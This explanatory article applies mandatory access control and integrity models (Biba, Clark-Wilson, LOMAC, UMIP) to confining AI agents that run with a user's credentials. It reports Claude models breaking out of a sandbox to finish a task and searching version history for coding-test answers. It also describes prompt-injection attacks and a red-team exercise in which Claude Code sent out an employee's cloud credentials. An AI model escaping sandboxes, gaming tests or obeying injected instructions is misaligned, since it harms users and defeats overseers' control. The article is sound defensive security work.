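# Mandatory access control and integrity models as a template for confining AI agents

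## Mandatory access control and the problem of an agent with its user's credentials

Mandatory access control (MAC) refers to operating-system mechanisms that enforce rules which neither a program nor the person running it can override. Most of the ideas date from the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted to keep classified and unclassified work on one shared computer. Linux servers, Android phones and Windows PCs all use mechanisms descended from that work. MAC now has a new use in confining AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out, and many agents have access to the files, keys and accounts of whoever started them.

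Many programmers run an AI assistant on a laptop under their own login. One such assistant reads the user's mail and some web pages, edits the files in one project folder, pushes code to a shared server with the user's SSH key (a file that proves the user's identity to remote machines), and sends mail in the user's name. The login allows it to do much more than this.

| | What the work requires | What the login permits |
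|---|---|---|
| Files | Read and write one project folder | Read, change or delete every file the user owns, from tax records to other clients' projects |
| Mail | Read the messages that bear on the task, send a few replies | Read the whole archive, delete it, write to anyone |
| SSH key | Push to one code repository | Log in to every server that accepts the key, or copy the key itself |
| Network | Fetch web pages, reach the code server | Send any data to any host |
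| Programs | Run an editor, a compiler and some tests | Start any program the user can start, with the same rights |

The assistant holds the rights in the right-hand column because the user started it, not because anyone granted them to it. Security engineers call such permissions ambient authority. Simply removing them would not solve the problem. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can access its user's files, command line and network, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a coding agent without that access has limited usefulness.

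### Discretionary control and the Trojan horse

In access control terms, the assistant is a *subject*, the active party that requests access. What it asks to use, such as a file, a mailbox or a network host, is an *object*. Personal computers mostly rely on *discretionary access control*, in which the owner of an object decides who may use it and can change that decision at any time. Every program the owner runs inherits the owner's rights.

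Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described an attack that exploits this weakness, called the Trojan horse, and credited D. J. Edwards with identifying it. An attacker offers a system's operators a program so useful that they run it even though they didn't write it, and hidden code in the program copies files or passwords for the attacker. Anderson thought a text editor would be the ideal program for this, because it already needs the access to users' files that the hidden code abuses. A coding assistant needs that access too.

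*A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), from the US National Computer Security Center, describes a case with two users. Doe owns a sensitive file and has set its access list so that nobody else can read it. To get the contents, Drake writes a useful utility with a copying routine hidden inside, and creates a file that Doe's programs can write to and Drake's programs can read. When Doe runs the utility, it works as expected, but it also runs with Doe's identity, so it can read the sensitive file and copy the contents into Drake's file without breaking any access rule.

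A mandatory rule blocks the theft when the utility tries to copy Doe's data into Drake's file. Suppose the system gives every subject and object a *label*, either "sensitive" or "non-sensitive", that ordinary users cannot change. Doe and Doe's file are labeled sensitive, and Drake and Drake's file are labeled non-sensitive. The utility takes on Doe's label when Doe runs it, so it can still read Doe's file. But the system forbids a sensitive subject to write to a non-sensitive object, whatever the object's access list permits, so the copy fails. Jordan concludes that discretionary control prevents accidents and keeps honest users from browsing in other people's files, but that it is not enough to stop a determined thief.

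Military secrecy levels are only one use for labels. *The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998) calls a policy mandatory if an administrator tightly controls both its rules and the assignment of labels. Under that definition, an administrator could give the assistant's process one label and the project folder another, and permit the process to write only to that folder. The process would then be unable to reach the tax records, even though the user who started it can open them. Loscocco and colleagues, who worked at the US National Security Agency, were as concerned with flawed programs as with malicious ones. They also thought the controls were worth having on a personal computer whose user is its administrator, because that person can keep the two roles separate and run everyday programs in the less privileged one.

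Mainstream systems still relied largely on discretionary control. Ten years later, *Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2008) described discretionary mechanisms as more user-friendly but still vulnerable to Trojan horses and to attacks on buggy software.

### The reference monitor

Some component has to enforce the rules. Anderson called it the *reference monitor*. It compares every access that a running program attempts with what the subject may do, and it distinguishes kinds of access, so that permission to read a file does not bring permission to write to it. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

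- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every access, including those that the operating system's own services make.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are satisfied that it is correct.

Anderson wanted the mechanism to be small because operating systems of the day contained 100,000 instructions or more, much of that code had unlimited privileges, and he saw no practical way to check every path through a program that large.

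The assistant's monitor could sit in the operating system or in the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and applies permissions. The harness has more information about the task. But when the assistant asks to run a command, the harness can check only a line of text, and the program that line starts may open a thousand files. The operating system handles each request to open a file. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, warn that checking only tool calls can leave gaps, and they consider the choice of layer an open research problem.

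### Confinement, least privilege and acceptability

Even a perfect monitor does not control what a program does with data it is allowed to have. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives data to somebody else's service program. The customer can see the wrong output if the service does its job badly, but there is generally no sign if it leaks the data to its owner. *Confining* the service means running it so that it can pass information only to its caller. Banning it from calling any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, and proposed that any program which a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Data can still get out through storage that others can read, through covert channels such as deliberate changes in the load on the machine, and through legitimate outputs. Lampson's example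 of a legitimate output is the bill for the service, which leaks a few bits or tens of bits if its format is suitably restricted. The assistant's legitimate outputs are emails and code, which can carry any information. Anthropic observes that the log also gives no sign of a leak when hostile text has steered an agent into sending data away, because it shows only a successful and authorised call.

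In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave a commercial reason for confinement. They were less concerned about disobedient staff than about complex programs from outside suppliers, which a firm needs but cannot afford to write or audit itself. Two of their eight design principles are good standards for judging any access control scheme, including one for agents.

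*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs. The assistant badly violates it, because it has access to the whole home directory when it needs only one folder. *Psychological acceptability* is the principle that the interface should be easy enough for people to apply the protection correctly and routinely, and that the mechanism should match their own picture of what needs protecting. People who must translate that picture into a very different specification language will make errors.

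The two principles conflict. A user might think of the assistant's job as "edit the project and leave everything else alone", but a policy that enforces this has to name the compiler's temporary files, the shared libraries, the test database and whatever else the project turns out to depend on. The more restrictive that list is, the more often the policy blocks legitimate work.

### How an agent differs from a Trojan horse

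A Trojan horse contains its malicious code before anyone runs it, so a careful buyer can inspect the code or refuse software from strangers. The assistant's code may contain nothing malicious, but hostile instructions can arrive later in an email.

This is possible because a language model takes in the user's request, the harness's instructions and the contents of each message and web page as one stream of text, with no reliable way to separate what it should obey from what it should only read. *Prompt injection* is text, taken in as data or as a request, that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a message that proposes a meeting might also tell the assistant to forward last month's invoices. The sender has no account on the laptop but doesn't need one, because the assistant acts with the user's authority. Engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy.

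In 1998 Loscocco and colleagues already saw the distinction between data and code vanishing, because an apparently harmless document could contain a program. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with web browsers, which load code from strangers on almost every page. But a browser generally fetches each script from an explicit web address and can restrict the script based on that address, whereas it is hard to establish where an instruction in an agent's text came from. Nor can an agent disregard everything its user did not type, since a tool's documentation, for example, has to change the agent's behaviour for the agent to use the tool. When an assistant learns from one bug report that the fault depends on another and reads that report as well, it is doing what its user wants, but an attacker can exploit the same ability to act on outside text.

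Ordinary programs also have a fixed set of functions. The maker of a phone app can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. An agent's task comes from a request in plain language, which changes from minute to minute. Christodorescu and colleagues take the case of a user who asks an agent to comment on a numbered issue at GitLab, a code-hosting site. The tightest policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and grants nothing more on the site. When the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything there. Erasing what the agent has read before working out the new permissions would be secure, but it would discard useful context. Keeping that context means deriving the permissions from material that includes strangers' text. A policy that an administrator wrote last month cannot adapt to each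 new request, but it can set an outer limit on what the agent may do for any of them.

An agent can also do damage when no attacker is involved. Anthropic has seen its Claude models break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Its more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unforeseen ways to reach a goal, some of which bypass limits that nobody had stated.

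The simplest remedy would be to tell the model what it must not touch and rely on it to comply. The model would then be its own reference monitor, and it fails Anderson's requirements because hostile text can alter its behaviour and nobody can verify it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves the other 1% for an attacker to exploit. Good models do better than that on a single try. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken, succeeded about 0.1% of the time at the first attempt. Anthropic puts the figure at 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the responses, and anyone who has the user's address can write to the assistant that many times.

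### What an access rule can bound

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by their source. In *user misuse*, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness, such as running a destructive command the person does not understand. In *model misbehaviour*, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. *Outside attacks* reach the agent through tools, files or the network, and include prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

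Real cases do not always fit these categories. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, in an exercise where staff play the attacker, tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker had written the instructions, but the user supplied them in good faith, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Defences inside the model work largely by noticing departures from what the user wants, and here there were none. Blocking the agent's access to the credentials file, or blocking the outgoing transfer, would have prevented the theft in every run.

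An access rule can block an action without anyone first determining whether a user, a model or an attacker is behind it. An assistant that cannot read a key cannot leak it, whether through model misbehaviour, an outside attack or careless misuse. Protection against deliberate misuse depends on who controls the policy. An employee on a company laptop cannot lift a rule that the administrator has set, but people who administer their own machines can switch the protection off. The system can at most ensure that they do so knowingly.

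The rule does not prevent any of these inside the boundary. An assistant that may write to the project folder can ruin the project, and one that may send mail can send the wrong thing to the wrong person. Asking the user to approve each such action would catch some of this, but only as long as the user keeps reading the requests.

Rules also differ in the kind of damage they are meant to prevent. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish the unauthorised release of information, a failure of *confidentiality*, from its unauthorised modification, a failure of *integrity*. Confidentiality fails if an email causes the assistant to attach a client's contract to its reply. Integrity fails if a web page about a common error causes the assistant to alter the project's build script and push the change. Every colleague who then builds the project runs the attacker's code, even if the attacker has never seen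 any of the project.

The rule that protected Doe's file covers only confidentiality. It kept the contents from flowing down to Drake, but the same utility, running with Doe's rights and label, could have overwritten the file with nonsense without breaking any rule. Preventing that requires labels that rank how trustworthy each subject and object is, and limits on what a trusted subject may read. Kenneth Biba worked out such rules in the 1970s.

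## Biba's integrity policies

Biba worked at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research company, on a secure version of the Multics time-sharing system for the US Air Force. He set out his rules in 1975. Later work usually cites the revised edition, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977).

Biba used *integrity* in a narrow sense. A program has it if people can trust the program to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one. Someone outside the system must first establish that the program works properly, and the access rules must then stop attackers from corrupting it. An attacker can corrupt a program directly, by overwriting its files, or indirectly, by getting it to take in bad data or call a bad subroutine. Biba compared direct corruption to an assault with a knife and indirect corruption to poisoning someone's food.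 Prompt injection is indirect corruption, since the attacker gets the assistant to make the damaging edit instead of touching the project directly.

Every subject s has an integrity level i(s), and every object o has a level i(o). An object's level depends on how much harm its sabotage could do. A subject's level depends on how far the organisation trusts its user, and should be no higher than the job requires. Biba borrowed the military's "confidential", "secret" and "top secret" and added compartments such as logistics or budget control, but three numbers are enough for the assistant:

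- Level 1: web pages and incoming mail
- Level 2: project files
- Level 3: the user's instructions and credentials

Suppose the user asks the assistant to fix a build error. The assistant reads the user's instructions (3) and the build script (2), looks up the error on a web page (1), and then edits the build script (2).

Under all three of Biba's main policies, a subject s may modify an object o only if i(o) ≤ i(s), a rule security engineers call "no write up". All three also allow a subject s₁ to invoke another subject s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁), because otherwise a corrupted program could use a more trusted one as its confused deputy. The policies differ in what happens when a subject reads.

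### Strict integrity

Under *strict integrity*, integrity levels never change, and a subject s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), a rule known as "no read down". Running a program counts as reading it.

The two rules guarantee that corruption cannot move upwards. If a subject reads one object and writes to another, the second object can rank no higher than the first. The same holds along any chain of programs, so nothing on a web page can reach the project files, however many programs handle it. The proof holds even if no program can resist bad input, but it depends on correct labels, because a malicious program labelled level 2 can ruin everything at level 2. Biba also conceded that the rules do little about non-malicious errors by a program that has the right to write.

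For the assistant, the guarantee costs too much:

| Assistant's level | Read the web page (1) | Read the build script (2) | Edit the build script (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |

No level permits the whole task, because reading the page requires a level of 1 and editing the script requires at least 2. Under strict integrity, an administrator would have to choose between an assistant that can look things up and one that can change the code.

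Biba still recommended strict integrity because he thought it gave the greatest practicable protection, and a simple rule that applies everywhere is easier to understand and verify. He accepted that some sites would find it too cumbersome. According to Young's lecture notes, *Modeling Integrity*, strict integrity is the only one of the policies that had much lasting influence, and it is what people usually mean by "the Biba model".

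Strict integrity reverses the secrecy rules that kept Doe's file from Drake, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had formalised at MITRE a few years earlier. Under their rules, a subject may read an object only if the object's secrecy level is no higher than its own, and may write to it only if that level is no lower. Secrets can therefore flow only upwards, whereas Biba's rules let corruption flow only downwards. Ray (2018) points out that a system needs separate labels for secrecy and integrity, because applying both sets of rules to one label would stop all information flow between levels. Biba's own example was a database of transport routes. Its secrecy level must be low because many unimportant programs may read it, but its integrity level must be high because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. Similarly, integrity level 3 protects the assistant's SSH key from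 being overwritten, but the assistant, at level 1, may still read the key because integrity rules always permit reading up.

### Low-water mark

The *subject low-water-mark* policy lets a subject read anything, but lowers its level to match. After each read, i(s) := min(i(s), i(o)). The write rule stays the same. If the assistant starts at level 3, the task goes as follows:

1. It reads the user's instructions, and its level is min(3, 3) = 3.
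2. It reads the build script, and its level is min(3, 2) = 2.
3. It reads the web page, and its level is min(2, 1) = 1.
4. It tries to edit the build script. This would require 2 ≤ 1, so the system refuses.

Biba proved that the low-water-mark policy, like strict integrity, prevents information from moving to a higher integrity level. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, the policy assumes that a subject introduces no corruption of its own but may pick some up from what it reads. An assistant that reads only trusted files keeps its integrity level, so if it invents a bad fix, it can still write that fix to the project.

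The policy is more permissive than strict integrity, but the order of events matters. The assistant could have edited the script if it had done so before reading the page. A programmer who looks something up before making a change would be unable to make the change. Biba called this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can cut itself off from files it needs and must then be restarted to regain access.

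Levels can only fall, because the minimum of two numbers is never larger than either. Raising a level again would require evidence that the bad input had left no trace, but a monitor that checks accesses can detect only that the assistant read the page. Restarting the assistant restores level 3, but the new copy lacks what the old one learned. At level 1, the old copy could save notes only to a level 1 file, so the new copy would drop to level 1 as soon as it read them. The operating system also treats the assistant as a single subject, so reading one page lowers the level of the whole assistant, which is why some agent systems label separate pieces of text instead.

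Biba also described an *object low-water-mark* policy, under which a subject can write to any object, but the object's level drops to the subject's if the subject's is lower: i(o) := min(i(s), i(o)). The assistant can now finish the task, but the build script drops to level 1. A compiler that reads the script also drops to level 1, as does any existing file the compiler overwrites. Biba expected careless programs to reduce every subject and object to the lowest level. The policy reveals improper changes but does not prevent them, and he thought it poorly suited to a computer system.

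In an *audit* version, the system calculates the same falling values but enforces nothing. For a software project, this would produce a list of files that text from the web might have influenced. Biba thought such a record could help a community of well-behaved users, though they would see it only after the damage was done.

### The ring policy

The *ring* policy drops the restriction on reading altogether. Levels stay fixed, a subject may read anything, and it may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s). (The Purdue notes give a narrower version, in which a subject can write only at exactly its own level. MITRE's text permits writing at or below it.)

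An assistant at level 2 can therefore read the web page, keep its level and edit the build script. If the page contains a prompt injection that tells the assistant to add a line to the script, the line goes in as well. The policy still protects against direct attack, since a level 1 program cannot write to the project itself. Beyond that, it relies on subjects to check what they read. Biba wanted somebody to verify that they do. This was reasonable for a program that parses a fixed file format, but nobody can yet verify it for a language model that reads free text.

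Biba offered the ring policy as a fallback for sites that found strict integrity unworkable, and Windows later adopted rules close to it.

### Trusted subjects and endorsement

Under strict integrity and the subject low-water mark, nothing can gain trust, but ordinary computing requires it. A software update from the network has to become part of the system, and messages from untrusted programs have to end up in a protected log. The usual solution is a *trusted subject*, a program exempt from the rules. Biba already needed exemptions, mostly from the secrecy rules, for services such as the one that starts users' sessions. An appendix to his report proposes a way to give each service only the special operations its job requires.

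In practice, exemptions were often much broader. Hicks, Rueda and colleagues found that commercial operating systems with mandatory controls commonly marked awkward applications as "trusted" and let them bypass the labels. Karger, Austel and Toll of IBM complained in *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (2000) that trusted processes had always been exceptions to the models, so the mathematics did not cover the programs that mattered most. They also reported that the Biba model had seldom been used in practice, partly because Biba had not explained how to decide which programs deserve a high integrity level.

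Karger and colleagues proposed making the exemptions part of the model by giving each process two integrity levels, one for reading and one for writing. A process may read objects at or above its read level and write to objects at or below its write level. If the two levels are equal, the result is strict integrity. A process with a read level of 1 and a write level of 2 may read web pages and write to the project, which makes it an endorser, a program that raises the level of data after checking it. An independent laboratory would examine the program and sign a certificate stating its levels, which the operating system would read when starting the program. The model came from a project to build an operating system for smart cards, on which an airline, hotels and car rental firms might all run code without trusting one another. Karger and colleagues also designed it for large servers and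 supercomputers.

Giving the assistant itself these two levels would recreate the ring policy, and no laboratory could honestly certify the assistant. A small program that accepts only text formatted as a version number from a web page is a better candidate, because a laboratory could examine all of it. The program would still check only the format, so an attacker might supply the number of an old release with a known flaw.

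### Clark and Wilson's alternative

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed an integrity model without levels. They argued that a business protects its accounts by controlling which programs may change them and by dividing the work among several people. A clerk changes the ledger only by entering a transaction that keeps the books in balance, and someone other than the person who orders goods approves the payment.

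The Clark-Wilson model divides data into *constrained* items, whose integrity matters, and *unconstrained* items, such as keyboard input. Only a *transformation procedure*, a program certified to keep the data valid, may change a constrained item. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which items. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must turn it into valid data or reject it. *Separation of duty* applies to the procedures as well as to the business, so whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it.

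Many software teams already work roughly this way. The shared main version of the code is the constrained item, and the assistant's proposed change is unconstrained input, regardless of which web pages influenced it. The transformation procedure is the merge, which runs the tests and requires approval from someone other than the person who asked for the change. Nobody has to certify the assistant, but the arrangement protects only the shared version. The assistant's build script has probably already run on the user's laptop, with the user's rights, before any review.

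Karger and colleagues objected that Clark and Wilson gave no way to decide which procedures are valid, so certification had the same difficulty as Biba's levels. Li, Mao and Chen (2007) raised a separate problem in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*. The identity of the user and the program may not be enough to judge a request. Their example is `insmod`, a Linux tool that loads new code into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Administrators need to run it, but an attacker who has taken over a file-transfer server might get the server to start a command shell and the shell to start `insmod`. Each step looks legitimate, because some servers have good reasons to start shells, shells routinely start `insmod`, and `insmod` is meant to load kernel code. Only the history shows that the request came from the network. A low-water mark keeps a crude record of that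 history in a single value.

### LOMAC

The best-known attempt to make the low-water mark practical is LOMAC, which Timothy Fraser built at NAI Labs. He thought earlier mandatory controls had not been widely adopted because they broke existing software, added administrative work or disrupted people's habits. In *LWM*, a mailing-list message, Fraser (2000) explained that he had prioritized compatibility over quality of protection. Type enforcement could confine programs more tightly, but with a low-water mark the kernel sets every level without input from the user.

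*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) described a module that administrators could load into a standard Linux kernel without configuring it. The module has two integrity levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files are high, and the network, downloads and ordinary users' files are low. Its 25 rules assign each file a level according to its location. A process inherits the level of the process that started it and drops to low when it first reads a low file or receives network data. From then on it cannot modify high files, even if it runs as root, the account that can normally do anything on Linux.

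Linux users very often join two commands with a pipe, so that the output of one becomes the input of the other, and early versions broke this. Fraser often piped the output of `ps`, which lists the running programs, into `less`, which displays text a page at a time. `ps` dropped to low integrity after reading some low-level system information. It could then no longer write to the pipe, which was still at high integrity, so `less` displayed nothing. Fraser solved this by treating all the programs in one job as a single subject, so that they drop together. This worked for commands that people typed, but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs.

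LOMAC also needed trusted programs, which it never demotes:

- the program that fetches network settings from a server and writes them into configuration files
- the system logger
- the SSH server, without which nobody could administer the machine remotely
- a copying tool called `lup`, with which an administrator can raise a downloaded file to the high level after checking it

An attacker who took over one of these programs while it ran at the high integrity level could change any high-integrity file that Linux's ordinary permissions allowed the program to change.

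LOMAC slowed the system modestly in Fraser's performance tests. Compiling a Linux kernel took 3.1% longer, the rate at which programs could start fell by 16.4%, and a web server showed no measurable slowdown. The evidence on usability was much thinner, consisting of an anecdote rather than a formal study. NAI Labs' chief scientist tested LOMAC on his workstation and switched it off because of a bug. Fraser fixed the bug and reinstalled LOMAC but forgot to tell him, and the chief scientist did not notice for 11 days, though he had used the machine only lightly.

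A process could still bypass the checks by mapping a file into its memory and changing it there. High-level processes could not properly use the shared directory for temporary files, so the Emacs editor and the gcc compiler would not run at the high level.

LOMAC's most important compromise for the assistant is that it puts the user's own files, including the project, at the same low level as the web page. The assistant can therefore read the page and edit the build script freely. LOMAC protects the operating system from the assistant, but not the project from the page. Fraser had tried a version with three levels similar to those in the running example, with the system at the top, most user files and the internal network in the middle, and the outside network at the bottom. Users had to run separate text editors for middle and bottom files and choose the right one each time. He left that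 version out of the later release because it was too visible.

Later researchers worked on the point when a program loses its rights, which Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) call self-revocation in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*. Most programs cannot handle suddenly losing access to a file they are already writing, but they can handle a failure to open one. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, therefore blocks a program from opening the less trusted file if reading it would lead to self-revocation. If the assistant had the build script open for editing, it could not open a saved copy of the web page. It would get a clear error earlier, but it still could not do the task.

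### UMIP

Li and colleagues had the narrower goal of keeping a network attacker from taking over a Linux machine. Their system, UMIP (Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection), also gives each process a high or low integrity level, and a high process becomes low after contact with the network, messages from low processes or contaminated files. But UMIP needs no separate list of important files, because it uses Linux's ordinary permissions to identify them. If the permissions do not let every user write to a file, UMIP stops low processes from writing to it.

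UMIP also corrects a weakness in Biba's scheme, which uses a single level to express both an object's importance and the trustworthiness of its current contents. A system log, for example, is important but contains text from programs that communicate with untrusted parties. Giving the log a low level would let any compromised program erase it, while a high level would lead other programs to treat the untrusted text as reliable. UMIP takes a file's importance from its permissions and records contamination separately, in a permission bit that Linux no longer uses for ordinary files. Low-integrity processes still cannot write to a contaminated log unless an exception allows it, and a high-integrity process that reads the log normally drops to low.

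Much of the design work dealt with exceptions. Some programs keep their high integrity level in one situation: the SSH server when it receives network traffic, the display server when low-integrity programs send it messages, or a text editor when it opens a contaminated file. Others drop to low integrity but keep a few named rights. For example, the file-transfer server may still read the file of encrypted passwords, which it needs for logins. If an attacker makes the server start a shell, the shell does not inherit that right. The sample policy for a working server lists 17 programs.

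Li and colleagues ran the system for a few months on a server their research group used. They also simulated an attacker who had obtained a root shell over the network. From that shell they tried to install two rootkits (tools for keeping hidden control of a machine), mail out the password file and alter a user's web pages. UMIP blocked every attempt. The machine's overall benchmark score fell by 3%, although individual read and write operations took 16–18% longer.

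The exceptions are also the weak point, because an attacker who exploits a bug in an exempt SSH server can still take over the machine. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the exempt programs as black boxes and do not justify trusting them.

An assistant under UMIP would drop to low integrity when it opened its first web page. It could then no longer edit the project, because the user's files are not writable by everyone. The administrator could allow low-integrity processes to write to the project folder. The assistant could then finish the task, and UMIP would mark the build script as contaminated, so any build that read it would run at low integrity and could not alter the system. This is in effect an object low-water mark confined to one folder, which is more useful than Biba's version, where the whole machine drops to low integrity. But the mark exists only in the laptop's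 file system, so the user's colleagues would receive the script without it when the assistant pushed the change. UMIP restricts reading only for files owned by system accounts, so the assistant could also still read the user's SSH key.

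## Integrity labels on what an agent reads

LOMAC and UMIP lower the integrity level of a whole process because the operating system cannot determine which of the process's inputs led to its next write. The harness has more information because it assembles the model's input message by message, so it can record which text came from the user, which from the build script and which from a web page. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use such records to label an agent's messages, its tools or individual values. They differ mainly in how much untrusted text they show to the model that picks the actions.

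### Why one web page lowers the whole context

A model's *context* is all the text it has when it picks its next action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) explains how the origin of that text gets lost. The model receives everything as one stream of tokens (short pieces of text) and applies the same computation to all of them. The markers that introduce a user's turn are tokens too, so an attacker can copy them into a web page. Position and formatting give statistical clues about where text came from, but an attacker can also imitate those. Processors and databases avoid this problem by keeping track of what counts as an instruction separately from the content. A processor checks separate permissions before it executes anything in memory, and a database can receive a command and the user's data through different channels.

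Bhattarai and Vu conclude that any separation of commands from data that a model learns from text alone is forgeable, meaning that some attacker's text will pass as an instruction with non-zero probability. They only sketch a proof, and the probability may be tiny, but a weaker claim is enough to justify labels. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, point out that every token in the context can influence the output, and that measuring this influence typically requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't give. If a harness cannot rule out that a web page influenced the next action, it has to treat the action as influenced.

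Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this assumption into FIDES, a system from Microsoft. In the simplest version, every message has the label T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and the join of two labels, written ⊔, is the less trusted of the two. When a message with label ℓ arrives, the label c of the context becomes

c := c ⊔ ℓ

and whatever the model produces next gets the label c. This is Biba's subject low-water mark, applied to a context instead of a process. If the assistant reads the user's request (T) and then a web page (U), everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, even a sentence it copied from the request.

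A label can also be a set of people. An integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data, and a join takes the union of the lists. A confidentiality label lists everyone who may read the data, and a join takes the intersection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore isn't allowed to send the reply to Marco without asking, which prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

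Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues for legitimately getting a better label. It identifies which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. If the assistant can produce the same edit without the web page, the edit doesn't need the page's label. The method doesn't help if the assistant needed the page for the edit.

### What a falling label costs

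Costa and colleagues tested a falling context label on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack) and 36 goals that an attacker pursues through prompt injection. They added the label to an ordinary agent and blocked most consequential tool calls once the context was untrusted. Successful attacks fell from 152 to none. But the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, averaged over the four environments, fell from 84% to 42%. Biba had expected the low-water mark to cause this kind of trouble. The completion rate for travel tasks did not fall, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked.

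Microsoft has started to ship the mechanism as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the worked example in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), an agent sorts public bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. Reading this report makes the agent's context untrusted. The agent may still open the secrets file, but doing so also makes the context private. The tool that posts comments accepts only public contexts, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user. A tool that writes files cannot run in an untrusted context.

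Microsoft lists two limitations that matter for the assistant. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless someone explicitly removes that text. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public, so one missing label can let an attack through.

GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has a similar experimental feature. GitHub's server labels material from public repositories as untrusted and public, and material from private ones as trusted and private. This rule is easy to automate, but it would treat a customer's bug report as trusted if an employee pasted it into a private repository.

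Wider use could also bring what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. An agent can limit the spread by having a subagent do the reading. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent can use tools normally until it reads something untrusted, when its label drops and its tool calls are restricted. The agent that started it can keep its own rights as long as it does not read the subagent's answer.

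### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a coarser rule that needs no labels on data. Under its Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or start a new session with an empty context. Bhattarai and Vu call a very similar combination the "lethal trifecta". The assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' mail, has the user's files and SSH key, and can push code and send messages.

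Under a low-water mark, the assistant loses its rights only when it reads something untrusted. Like strict integrity, the Rule of Two requires a restriction in advance: the designer gives up one property whether or not any untrusted text appears. Starting a new session, like restarting a demoted process, discards what the assistant has learned.

Unlike both of Biba's policies, the rule also allows an agent to read untrusted text and change things, as long as it has no access to anything sensitive. An assistant that reads web pages and edits an open-source project in an otherwise empty virtual machine could satisfy the rule, yet a prompt injection could still corrupt the build script. The rule prevents this only if somebody classifies the project as a sensitive system.

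Labels allow a more flexible version. Microsoft describes a policy for GitHub that bars an agent from posting to a public channel once its context contains both untrusted and private data. These are roughly Meta's three conditions, but the harness checks which ones have actually occurred. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never triggers the policy and can run unattended.

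### SEAgent: labels on tools and a graph of flows

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, present SEAgent, which they describe as a mandatory access control framework for agents. An administrator labels the tools, the agents and the document databases that agents search for relevant passages, instead of labeling the text itself.

| Labelled component | Attributes and possible values |
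|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on (local, external, physical); action (read, write, execute); sensitivity (low, moderate, high); integrity of its results (trusted, unfiltered); privacy of its results (general, personal) |
| Agent | Integrity (trusted, unfiltered) |
| Document database | Integrity (trusted, unfiltered); privacy (general, personal) |

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tool calls and databases, and an arrow shows that information passed from one node to another. Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the paths in the graph with its policies. Each policy has a path, a condition on the attributes along it, and one of three outcomes: deny, ask or allow. SEAgent tries the most specific policies first and applies the first one that matches. If none match, it allows the call. When the outcome is "ask", the user can refuse the call, allow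 it once or allow that pattern permanently.

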